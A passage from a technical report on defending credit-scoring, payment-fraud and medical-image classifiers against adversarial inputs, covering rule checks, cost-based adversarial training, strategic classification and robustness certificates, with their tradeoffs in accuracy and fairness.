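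A bank could find out with a small trial on its own data, using examples that are quick to generate but may not be valid. Generating up to four times as many of these brought no further gain in the text experiments, nor did increasing the number from 1,500 to 6,000 for malware. If a few thousand don't make a credit model more robust to a constrained attack, a few million probably won't either, and the bank will have to generate valid ones.

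## Can a defence be built from domain rules and attackers' costs?

Adversarial training changes how the model responds to altered records. A bank can also use its knowledge of finance, such as which records are impossible and how much a fraudster would have to pay to change a field.

### Rejecting records that break a rule

The simplest defence of this kind checks each record against the domain rules before the classifier scores it, and sets aside any record that breaks them.

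Checking inputs against domain rules stops an intruder who edits the numbers without knowing the rules, and it also catches ordinary data errors. But it does not stop a borrower who asks for less money, since that application obeys every rule. Zeng and colleagues enforced the rules during their attack, so the thousands of altered loans they produced would all pass the check. Clipping extreme values also gave no reliable protection in the same tests.

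The check can also block honest customers. The instalment formula rejects almost no real loans if the program allows for rounding, but the 5,000 rules that CaFA mined from one bank's data would have blocked more than a tenth of real customers.

### Adding rules on purpose

If rules hinder attacks, a bank might invent more of them. In their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues added new yes-or-no fields, each computed from two existing ones:

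new field = 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average, otherwise 0

Suppose the average loan is 15,000 dollars and the average income 75,000. An applicant who earns 60,000 and asks for 16,000 is above average on one field only, so the new field is 1. If an attack cuts the loan to 14,500, both values are below average and the record breaks the rule unless the new field changes to 0. But the new field is also an input to the model, so changing it may push the risk score the wrong way for the attacker.

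The group paired only the most important mutable features, and kept the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of fields. With 28 fields, that means four features and six new rules. The extra fields did not noticeably change the models' ordinary performance. These are the success rates of the genetic search MOEVA:

| Defence | Loans, neural network | Loans, random forest | Phishing, random forest |
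|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 41.5% | 31.9% |
| Adversarial retraining | 82.0% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| Engineered rules | 80.4% | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.8% | 15.9% |

The engineered rules protected the neural network for loans about as well as retraining did, but four in five attacks still succeeded. On botnet traffic, the rules cut the attack success rate against a neural network from 100% to zero, but slightly raised it against a random forest, from 5.4% to 6.6%.

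Even the moderate gains are open to doubt. The attacker in these tests knew about the new fields, but the search apparently had to find matching values for them by itself. The gradient attack CPGD failed completely on loans because it could no longer satisfy the rules. A real applicant would not have this problem, because the bank's software would compute the new fields. An attack could also recompute them after every change, as the later attack CAPGD does with the instalment. Any remaining protection would have to come from how the model uses the new fields.

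The group's lead researcher, Simonetto, is more cautious in a later doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024). Simonetto repeats the experiment but presents it mainly as evidence that constraints hinder attacks, and concedes that adaptive attacks might breach the defence. Engineered rules make a test harder to run, but a bank shouldn't count that difficulty as security until someone has tried the recomputing attack.

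### A bank tests its overdraft system

Most experiments on credit use public data, but Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested a system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg (*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, 2020). When a payment would overdraw a customer's account, the system either approves it automatically or recommends rejection. An employee can overrule a rejection, but nobody reviews the approvals at the time, so a fraudster who fools the model gets the money.

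The system was a random forest of 500 trees with 80% accuracy on test data. It had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. An attacker could change 16 of its 46 features. Three standard attacks changed the model's answer on 17% to 80% of the requests, but every altered record broke the bank's rules.

Ghamizi and colleagues then built a genetic search called CoEvA2, a forerunner of MOEVA. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

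- the size of the rule violations, with a weight of 1,000;
- one divided by the overdraft amount, with a weight of 100;
- the model's probability for the correct answer, with a weight of 2;
- the distance from the original request, with a weight of 1.

Starting from 4,000 requests that the system had correctly rejected, the search found valid overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units for 8.45% of them. Without the second term, the search fooled the system on 18.8% of the requests, but never for more than 1,000 units. That version would look more successful in a test that counts only wrong answers, but it would be less useful to a thief.

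The researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the adversarial examples and ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 new requests. It found no adversarial examples, and they describe the system as immune to their attack. This is a good result, but it covers only one attack with one set of weights, and a different search might still succeed. The paper also doesn't report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests.

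The bank could still use the retrained forest as a check on the original. Ghamizi and colleagues ran both and treated a request as suspicious if the original approved it and the retrained one rejected it. The two will also disagree about some honest customers. At roughly 13,300 requests a month, a 1% disagreement rate would give employees about 133 extra cases to review, which seems manageable.

Four years later, Simonetto tested five neural networks on about 1.09 million records from the same bank, using CAA, a stronger attack. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of the network RLN from 43.3% to 75.5%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance, but lowered VIME's from 8.1% to 1.2%. STG had a robust accuracy of 73.0% without any defence. It had also been the most robust undefended network on the public loan data, so its robustness was probably not specific to one dataset.

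### Removing or verifying the fields an attacker controls

A model that never sees a field can't be fooled through it. Kireev and colleagues used this as a benchmark for their own defences. They replaced every field that an attacker could change with zero, in training and in testing, and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Task | All fields | Changeable fields removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
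| Detecting Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home-loan default | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, removing the fields costs almost nothing, and Kireev and colleagues saw no need to test a more elaborate defence. The payment model loses about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The home-loan model loses more than two thirds, which is unsurprising when the attacker can change most of its fields. Any cleverer defence has to be more accurate than the third column, because a bank could otherwise just delete the fields and be safe from the assumed attacker. (A less drastic option is a monotonic model, which fixes the direction in which a field can move the score.)

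Verifying a field, for example by asking for a payslip, lets a lender keep using it. Checking every application would be expensive, so the lender could score each one twice, once with the stated income and once with a cautious estimate, and ask for a payslip only if the decision changes. This targets the applicants who would gain from lying. Verification wouldn't stop applicants from making truthful changes, such as asking for a smaller loan, but the lender may be happy to accept those.

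### Putting a price on each change

Removing a field treats it as either safe or unsafe, but most fields are somewhere in between. Kireev and colleagues therefore describe an attack with three quantities:

- c(x, x′), the cost of turning record x into record x′;
- g(x), the gain if the attack succeeds;
- the utility, g(x) − c(x, x′), which is the attacker's profit.

A cost-bounded attacker can make any change that costs no more than a fixed budget ε. A utility-bounded attacker will make any change that leaves a profit of at least τ. If the gain g(x) doesn't depend on the change, the utility-bounded attacker also has a budget, g(x) − τ, which is larger for more valuable targets.

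The total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate changes. The group estimated some of these from prices on darknet markets and simply assumed others:

| Task | Change | Assumed cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Type of device | 0.10 |
| Payments | Email domain | 0.20 |
| Payments | Type of card | 20 |
| Home loans | Hour of the appointment | 0.10 |
| Home loans | Income, per extra dollar | 1 |
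| Home loans | Car ownership | 100 |
| Home loans | Education or family status | 1,000 |
| Home loans | One round of credit piggybacking | 10,000 |

In credit piggybacking, a person with a good credit history shares it for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each round moves the buyer's credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The attacker's gain is the amount of the payment or loan. For Twitter bots, the attacker buys likes, retweets and replies, and the gain is the number of followers.

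Their attack is a greedy search. At each step it tries every possible change to a single field and picks the one with the highest value of

(rise in the model's score for the answer the attacker wants) ÷ (cost of the change)

For example, suppose changing the device raises the score for "genuine" by 0.02 and changing the card raises it by 0.40. Changing the card has twenty times the effect but costs 200 times as much, so the search changes the device first. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one didn't improve the results. The median attack cost the same as the cheapest possible one, though a few cost more than 100 times as much.

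Averaged over three models, the search succeeded against 45.3% of payments with a budget of $10, 56.6% with $30 and 68.2% with no limit. The $10 result is the most worrying, because that budget is too small to buy a different type of card. All those attacks therefore relied on changing the device and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents. The success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against the neural network TabNet, but logistic regression was only 62% accurate.

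### Training against affordable changes

The search is too slow for adversarial training, so Kireev and colleagues replace the set of affordable records with a larger, simpler set that PGD can handle:

1. Use one-hot encoding for the categories, but allow fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Price a partial switch in proportion. If the cheapest switch to another category costs 20 dollars, going halfway costs 10.
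3. Give each numeric field one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. Where the true cost is curved, as with piggybacking, transform the field first so that the cost becomes a straight line.
4. Run PGD, and after each step bring the record back to the nearest point whose total cost is within the budget.

The last step is a standard projection, because the allowed region is a distance ball in which each field has its own weight. In the utility-bounded version, each record's budget is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative.

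The larger set contains every record the attacker can afford, but also some that nobody could submit. A fraudster with a budget of 10 dollars can't change the type of card, yet training includes payments made half with one type and half with another. The model therefore learns to resist some impossible attacks, which probably makes it less accurate.

On payments, training with a fixed budget worked as intended, since attackers did well only if they spent more than that budget. Training for a budget of 30 dollars reduced accuracy so much that deleting the three fields would have been better. On home loans, an attacker who could spend 1,000 dollars could still make a large profit against a model trained for a budget of 10 dollars.

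Budgets that depend on the target's value worked better than fixed budgets against profit-seeking attackers. On home loans, training that ignored any attack worth less than a million dollars still cut the attack success rate by 40%, with no effect on accuracy. Fixed budgets helped little there, probably because they were too small. The largest was around 10,000 dollars, while a successful attack on an undefended model brought an average profit of 400,000 to 600,000 dollars, so an attacker could easily spend more than the budget.

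### One budget for every case

An invented example shows how a flat budget can protect the wrong cases. A fraudster has two stolen cards and plans a purchase of 200 dollars on one and 2,000 on the other. The bank's model would block both as they stand, but a disguise costing 20 dollars gets the small one through and a disguise costing 70 dollars gets the large one through. Assume that training makes the model resist every disguise within its budget:

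| Defence | Purchase of 200 dollars | Purchase of 2,000 dollars | Fraudster's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | gets through | gets through | 180 + 1,930 = 2,110 |
| Flat budget of 60 | blocked | gets through | 1,930 |
| Budget of value minus 500 | gets through | blocked | 180 |

The flat budget stops half of the attacks but prevents less than a tenth of the attackers' profit. Raising it to 70 dollars would stop both attacks, but the model would then have to resist 70-dollar disguises on every small payment and would lose accuracy on honest customers. The last row uses a margin τ of 500 dollars, which leaves the small purchase unprotected and gives the large one a budget of 1,500 dollars. The bank accepts a minor loss on the small purchase in order to prevent a major loss on the large one.

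Kireev and colleagues report that training with a fixed budget of 4,000 dollars raised the attacker's utility on home loans. Part of the increase may arise because they measure utility as the average profit of successful attacks. In the invented example, that average rises from 1,055 to 1,930 dollars under the flat budget, although the total falls. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because fixed budgets generally brought little improvement on home loans. But a bank comparing defences should add up its losses instead of averaging them over successful attacks.

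Kireev and colleagues recommend value-based budgets when the bank doesn't know what kind of attacker it faces. These did better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget.

### When people respond to a published rule

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the people being classified are not necessarily dishonest. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant then changes their own features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The Jury must choose a classifier that will still be accurate after this response.

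Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants who have at least 5,000 dollars in savings. Approval is worth 300 dollars to an applicant, and borrowing from a relative to inflate the balance costs 10 cents per dollar, so applicants will borrow as much as 3,000 dollars to qualify. The lender can allow for this by publishing a threshold of 8,000 dollars. Applicants with less than 5,000 dollars would have to pay more than approval is worth to reach it, so the lender accepts only the people it wanted.

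Hardt and colleagues show that a nearly optimal method exists for a whole family of costs, which they call separable. In the simplest case, every record y has a price p(y), and moving from x to y costs

max(0, p(y) − p(x))

If an attacker's cost depends only on the price of each record, and moving to a cheaper record is free, the Jury can reduce a record with many fields to a single number and choose a threshold on it.

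Under this method, some qualified applicants have to spend money to be accepted. Someone with 6,000 dollars in savings meets the lender's standard but has to spend 200 dollars to reach the published threshold. Costs also differ between applicants. Someone who has to pay 30 cents for each added dollar can add only 1,000 dollars, so this lender would turn away anyone with that cost and savings between 5,000 and 7,000 dollars. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives an efficient method for a small number of groups with different costs, but the method needs a further assumption about how those costs are related. That assumption holds automatically if there is only one group or everyone has the same costs.

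Kireev and colleagues point out that work on strategic classification usually counts the gain as plus or minus one. This may be reasonable for students applying to the same college, but it gives a fraud of 200 dollars the same value as one of 2,000.

### Known costs

All these methods require the defender to know what a change costs the attacker. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones. But a cautiously low bound means the model must resist larger changes, which reduces its accuracy. They also say the main limitation of their work is that it depends on correct cost estimates.

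Some of the cost estimates look too high. In the table, claiming an extra dollar of income costs a dollar, but typing a larger number into a form is free unless the bank checks it. If the bank did check, the estimate would be more realistic, because the applicant would need a forged document or a helpful employer. Prices can also change quickly. If cards that now cost 20 dollars fell to 5, an attacker with a budget of 10 dollars could afford a change that the bank had considered out of reach.

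Adding up the costs of separate changes is another simplification, because the price per attack can be far below the sum in the table. A fraudster who buys software to disguise a device pays once and uses it for hundreds of purchases, and a single stolen identity may supply a new name, address and phone number together.

### Independent fields

Kireev and colleagues treated the changeable fields as independent, but a fraud detector's averages and counts depend on the payment. Suppose a card has been used for four payments today, averaging 50 dollars. If a thief then spends 500, the count becomes five and the average becomes 140. The thief chose only the amount, so adversarial training that changed the three values separately would prepare the model for the wrong attacks.

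In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo et al. (2023) alter raw payments while training a card fraud model and update the computed fields to match. This is closer to what a fraudster does than altering the computed fields directly. However, the bank must rerun its feature calculations for every altered payment, which could be slow if they depend on long histories.

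### Constant gain

A card thief can increase the gain by buying something more expensive, but the budgets based on value assume that the gain is fixed. Kireev and colleagues tested this assumption on payments by letting the attacker raise the amount at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. Attacks on undefended models did about as well as before. Training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably protected better, and some models with a loose profit margin resisted more attacks than models with a tight one.

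This test was mild because each extra dollar of gain cost the attacker a dollar, so raising the amount was worthwhile only if it happened to fool the model. With a stolen card, the extra dollar is free, at least up to the card's limit. The overdraft study suggests that this difference could be important, because CoEvA2 found valuable attacks only when it searched for large amounts. A bank that sets budgets by value should repeat the test with increases that cost the attacker nothing, or base each budget on the most that a thief could take from the account.

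## Can robustness be proved for these classifiers?

Every robustness figure so far in this report comes from attacks. When an attack fails, a longer search may still find a change that fools the model, as happened with some of the botnet detectors. A certificate proves that, for a given input, no change within a stated limit can alter the model's prediction.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, whereas tests with actual attacks give an upper limit. For example, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network that classifies small pictures of clothing with 89.1% accuracy. Its certified accuracy with a budget of 0.25 is 83.65%, so no attack within that budget can push its accuracy on the test pictures below 83.65%.

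A certificate for a test loan doesn't cover the next applicant's loan. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, warn that this kind of local guarantee may not carry over when the inputs change after deployment. A bank could instead compute a certificate for each application as it arrives. If the answer is the same everywhere within ε of the submitted record, an applicant who altered the record by less than ε gained nothing, because the original would have received the same answer. (That answer may still be wrong.)

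### Bounding every layer

Bound propagation follows a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. Suppose a record has two rescaled fields, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and an attacker can move each by 0.1. The network has two hidden units, which output zero whenever their sum is negative:

1. Replace the inputs with ranges: a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Compute the range of each hidden unit. The unit a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which becomes 0 to 0.3. The unit a + b − 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
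3. Pass these ranges to the next layer. If the risk score is twice the first unit plus the second, it is at least 2 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.
4. Compare this with the bank's limit. If the bank rejects every score above 0.15, no allowed change can get this record approved.

The true lowest score is 0.3, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.4. The bound is lower than this because it combines the two units' minimums, which can't occur together. If the limit were 0.25, the method would therefore give no certificate, although the record would still be safe. The gap between the bound and the true lowest score tends to grow with each layer.

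An exact method gives each hidden unit a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active, and a solver works through the combinations. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that this becomes impractical with around 1,000 such variables. The solver can stop early and still give a valid but looser bound.

A proof must also match the arithmetic the computer performs, including its rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested a verifier called MN-BaB on networks with hidden backdoors. For all but one of the backdoors, MN-BaB wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy.

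### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify the copies and return the most common answer.
3. Use the votes to compute p, a cautious lower limit on the winning answer's share.
4. If p is above one half, the answer is certified for every change with an L2 distance below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

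Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,100 of 10,000 copies vote to reject a loan. The true share might be slightly below 91%, so a cautious choice is p = 0.90. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because altering the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. After a change of size d, the winning share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This lower bound is about 75% for d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64.

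The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original model. It also has a small chance of being wrong, typically one in 1,000, because p is an estimate. The method typically classifies 100,000 copies of each input, according to *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022). *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives computing time as the method's main weakness.

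A radius of 0.64 exceeds the budget of 0.5 used in most of the loan tests, but it requires a lot of noise. If loan amounts run from 0 to 40,000 dollars and the program rescales them to between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars. Nearly all the noisy copies would also violate the instalment formula. This doesn't invalidate the proof, but a credit model is unlikely to give 90% of such copies the same answer unless it relies on very little of the record.

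### What the constraints change

A certificate that covers every input within ε also covers every valid record in that range, so it is sound without anyone having to write rules for which records are valid.

A certifier that ignores how features depend on each other may also be needlessly strict. In the earlier example, the applicant can lower the risk score by 0.05 by asking for a smaller loan, but the smaller instalment raises it by 0.03, so the net reduction is 0.02. A certifier that ignores the instalment formula has to assume that the applicant could cut the loan and raise the instalment, for a reduction of 0.08. If the score is 0.04 above the limit, the model is safe against every valid change, but the certifier can't prove it.

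Constraints that freeze a field are easy to use. Bound propagation gives the field a single value instead of a range, and smoothing adds no noise to it, so the copies stay closer to the real record. Relations between fields are harder, but a solver can accept linear ones directly. If the rate and term are fixed, the instalment formula is linear in the loan amount. At 1% a month over 36 months, for example, the instalment is 0.0332 times the amount. If the applicant can also choose 60 months, the solver has to prove both cases, and each further choice multiplies the work. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) shows that a solver can handle linear, logical and whole-number constraints on tabular data, but it certifies models against altered training data, not altered applications.

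### Categories and mixed units

Under one-hot encoding, changing the value of one categorical field moves the input an L2 distance of about 1.41, so a certified radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even one such change. Raising the radius to 1.41 would also allow a numeric field to move across its whole range.

One remedy is a budget with two parts, a number of changed categories and a distance for the numeric fields. Horváth and colleagues certified such budgets for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one field, so a program can compute the exact distribution of the votes under noise without sampling. For the categories, it finds the most that each field could shift the score and adds up the largest shifts. These are the results on a public credit dataset with seven categorical fields, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on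 the two classes:

| Categories changed | No numeric change | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 47.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 26.0% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a certified balanced accuracy of 50% against any attack. Once an attacker can change a single category, these certificates are barely better than that, or worse. The top row shows 57.1% at a distance of 1.0, compared with only 9.7% for a model without the categorical fields, which suggests that fields an attacker can't change make a model much easier to certify.

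On medical records with only numeric fields, the same method certified 82.5% of cases in a breast cancer dataset at a distance of 0.7, up from 60.6% with an earlier method. On a diabetes dataset it certified 71.4%, but only at a distance of 0.05.

Separate certificates for numeric and categorical fields can't simply be combined. A numeric change might cut the winning vote from 90% to 60%, and a category change might cut it to 55%. Either change alone leaves the answer the same, but both together might not. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate that works with any classifier. Its only tabular test used a linear model on census data, which the paper describes as a sanity check. The method certified more than 30% of records at a distance of 1.9 with no category changed, but none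 beyond 0.75 with two changed.

Proofs can also treat a category as a mixture, such as 70% Visa and 30% Mastercard, because anything that holds for every mixture also holds for the pure categories. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, trained networks on such mixtures and required the shares to add up to one. This worked much better than an earlier version without that rule, but they tested the networks with attacks and did not prove that they were robust.

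### Tree ensembles

Decision trees handle mixed units well because each split tests only one field. A tester can let the loan amount change by up to 500 dollars and the length of employment by up to one year, keep age fixed, and then list the leaves of a tree that an attacker could reach. For an ensemble, adding up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree gives a safe bound on the worst total score. The bound may be loose because no single input may be able to reach all of those leaves. For example, one leaf might require a loan below 9,900 dollars and another a loan above 10,000.

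An exact answer requires searching for compatible leaves, which can take a long time. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

*CERBO* (November 2026) presents a certifier that can audit any deployed tree ensemble, but uses it for recourse, to prove that a rejected applicant has some action that would lead to approval. This is nearly the opposite of a robustness certificate, which would prove that no change within the applicant's means leads to approval. A lender that wants both guarantees has to separate the changes it welcomes, such as paying off a debt, from those it wants to resist.

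*Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) covers three credit datasets, but it measures how easily an answer flips when some of the evidence behind it fails. One of its measures uses a greedy search, which can miss a smaller change that would also flip the answer.

None of this work certifies a neural network on loans, payments or patient records against all attacks that stay within a budget and satisfy a full set of domain constraints. TabTransformer's 70.3% accuracy on attacked loans after adversarial training, for instance, is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest such attack.

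### Monotonic models

A model is monotonic in a field if its score can move in only one direction as that field rises and all the others stay the same. If a risk score can't fall when stated debt rises, nobody can lower it by overstating debt. This guarantee holds for every input and every size of change, so it doesn't need a perturbation budget.

Monotonicity gives the strongest guarantee where attackers can only add things. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) applies it to features of a program that an attacker can increase but not reduce. In lending, however, the usual lie is to understate a debt or overstate an income, and both lower the risk score in a monotonic model. Monotonicity does remove the odd regions where declaring more debt lowers the risk score, which a search attack would find.

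Monotonicity also makes some proofs possible with very little computation. Suppose an applicant states an income of 60,000 dollars and debts of 10,000, and the lender thinks the true figures could be as bad as 54,000 and 12,000. If the model is monotonic in both fields, the lender can score the application once more with the worse figures. If the model still approves it, no misstatement within those limits affected the decision.

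XGBoost can enforce monotonicity as it builds its trees. For neural networks, Liu and colleagues add a training penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, check the result with a solver, and keep multiplying the penalty by ten until the network passes. On Lending Club loans, they made 5 of 28 fields monotonic. Predicted risk can't fall with more bankruptcies or a higher debt-to-income ratio, and can't rise with a higher credit score, longer employment or a higher income. Loan amount, which a borrower can change most easily, isn't one of the five. The network was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.7% for a monotonic XGBoost.

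Other credit fields don't allow it. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) lists the slope of credit use over time, months since the last missed payment and changes in balance. If a balance rose from $100 to $300, the change is $200. If the earlier balance had been $200, the borrower would have owed more overall, but the change would be only $100. A score that rises with the change would therefore fall as past debt increased.

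In medicine, the direction has to come from clinical knowledge, because a direction learned from the data can be wrong. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) fixes the direction for bilirubin, blood urea nitrogen, systolic blood pressure and the Glasgow coma scale. Without the constraint, patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest coma, appeared to be at lower risk than those with a 6. No single direction works for potassium, since both high and low values are dangerous. The same is true for the pixels of a scan, because a brighter pixel doesn't in itself mean more disease.

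*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. Raising the tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of their tests, probably because patients with worse tumours had received stronger treatment. Making seven fields monotonic removed every reversal without reducing performance (AUC was 0.718 before and 0.723 after). But the model then made almost no use of tumour stage, and the study had only 435 patients.

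Monotonicity is one of several properties that a developer can prove for all inputs. Chen and colleagues also limited how much an attacker could move the score by changing a field that is easy to alter. Their detector of Twitter spam accounts satisfied five such properties, but the share of spam accounts it caught fell by 5.4%. A card-fraud model could limit the effect of the email domain in the same way.

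### Certificates for medical images

Smoothing suits scans better than records, because pixels share one scale and no equations link them, but certifying even small changes takes a lot of noise. A change of 0.002 per pixel, which misled the chest X-ray network described earlier, has an L2 distance of about 0.45 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, the certified radius is only about 0.32 even when 10,000 votes are unanimous, and about 0.38 when 100,000 are. More noise would extend the radius but hide more of the scan. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) attributes the small certified radii on large images to this loss of visibility.

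Few studies have certified the robustness of models for medical images. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) cites only two earlier studies of certified robustness in medical imaging, and one of them deals with outlining structures rather than diagnosis.

*CalCErt* concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The method groups images by confidence and bounds how much confidence and accuracy can differ after any change to the images of up to 0.1 in L2 distance. For two of the networks tested, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups across eight image datasets. For another network, it held for as few as 23% of the groups on three datasets where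 the test images differed from the earlier ones.

The bound from Fillioux and colleagues fails too often to be a proof. It depends on how steeply the classifier's confidence changes at the original image, but confidence may change more steeply at nearby images. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. Their method also doesn't certify that the diagnosis stays the same.

### Random changes and chosen ones

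Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model still gives the right answer after a random change, rather than the worst-case change. The random change is drawn from a stated distribution, such as the blur from a badly focused camera. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured it on images of bowel tissue sorted into nine classes. A ResNet-18 network was 90.68% accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was only slightly better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

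These figures are useful to a hospital, since slides go out of focus far more often than anyone tampers with them. But they don't measure resistance to an adversary, who chooses the change instead of drawing it at random. If one random change in 10,000 fools a model, its probabilistic robustness is 99.99%, yet an attacker who can follow the gradient may find such a change in a few steps. Even an attacker who guesses at random has a 63% chance of finding one in 10,000 tries.

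Smoothing also counts the classifier's answers under random noise, but it returns the majority answer, and the theorem uses the size of that majority to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the answer. The guarantee doesn't cover motion blur, which usually changes an image by far more than that radius. A hospital worried about both tampering and poor images would have to test for each.

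## What must a bank or hospital weigh and show before relying on a defence?

A defence changes a classifier's answers for everyone, including the many people who have not altered their inputs. A bank or hospital has to weigh the harm to those people against the attacks the defence would prevent. In some cases the bank or hospital, or the company that built the classifier, also has to satisfy a regulator.

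### False alarms

The loss of ordinary accuracy varies widely between studies. In Wiedeman and Wang's tests on heart traces, adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on one dataset and by more than 20 on another. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training cut the success of attacks on skin images by 58% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12%. With compression and filtering added, the loss fell to 3% and the defence blocked 72% of attacked images. This is weak evidence, because the only attack the paper describes in detail poisons the training data, and it reports no attack designed to get past the filters.

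When a classifier looks for something rare, a tiny rise in false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a defence. About 0.015% of European card payments are fraudulent. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, 1,500 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 1,200 of those:

| False alarm rate | Honest payments blocked | Frauds caught | Share of alarms that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,200 | 10.7% |
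| 0.2% | 20,000 | 1,200 | 5.7% |

If a defence moves the bank from the first row to the second, it blocks 10,000 more honest payments. Suppose each one costs the bank 5 dollars in staff time and lost business, and each fraud caught saves 100 dollars. The extra blocked payments then cost 50,000 dollars, which is what the bank saves by catching 500 frauds. The defence pays for itself only if fraudsters could otherwise disguise at least 500 (more than 40%) of the 1,200 payments that the old detector catches. The bank could lower the cost by using the defended model only on large payments.

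Bad loans are far more common than card fraud, so the calculation comes out differently. On the Lending Club data, the adversarially trained TabTransformer refuses about 51 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants than the ordinary one. It catches about 9 more bad loans if nobody attacks and about 125 more if every bad borrower does. If a share s of the bad borrowers attack, it catches roughly

9 + 116 × s

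more bad loans. Suppose a default costs the lender five times what a good loan earns. The 51 lost customers then cost as much as about 10 defaults, and the defence is worthwhile if just over 1% of bad borrowers attack. If a default costs only twice as much as a good loan earns, about 14% would have to attack. A lender can only guess at s, because public evidence of such attacks is so thin. The calculation also leaves out the 51 people who lose a loan they would have repaid.

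### Unequal effects

These drawbacks may affect some groups more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, adversarially trained a network on small photographs. The network correctly classified 93% of unaltered car images and 67% of attacked ones, but only 65% of unaltered cat images and 17% of attacked ones. The dataset has equal numbers of each animal and vehicle class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the gap. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still lists lower accuracy and less fair outcomes as possible drawbacks of making a model robust.

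Cars and cats are classes of object, but something similar could happen to groups of borrowers. In an invented example, a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. For people with long credit histories, the model relies mainly on the credit bureau's file, so an applicant who changes the form can lower the estimate by only 2 percentage points. The model relies on the form for people with short histories, who can lower the estimate by 8 points. To rule out manipulation, the lender has to refuse the first group above 18% and the second above 12%. If two honest applicants, one from each group, both had an estimated risk of 15%, the lender would accept the one with the long history and refuse the other. Young people and recent immigrants often have short credit histories, so they would probably receive most of the additional refusals.

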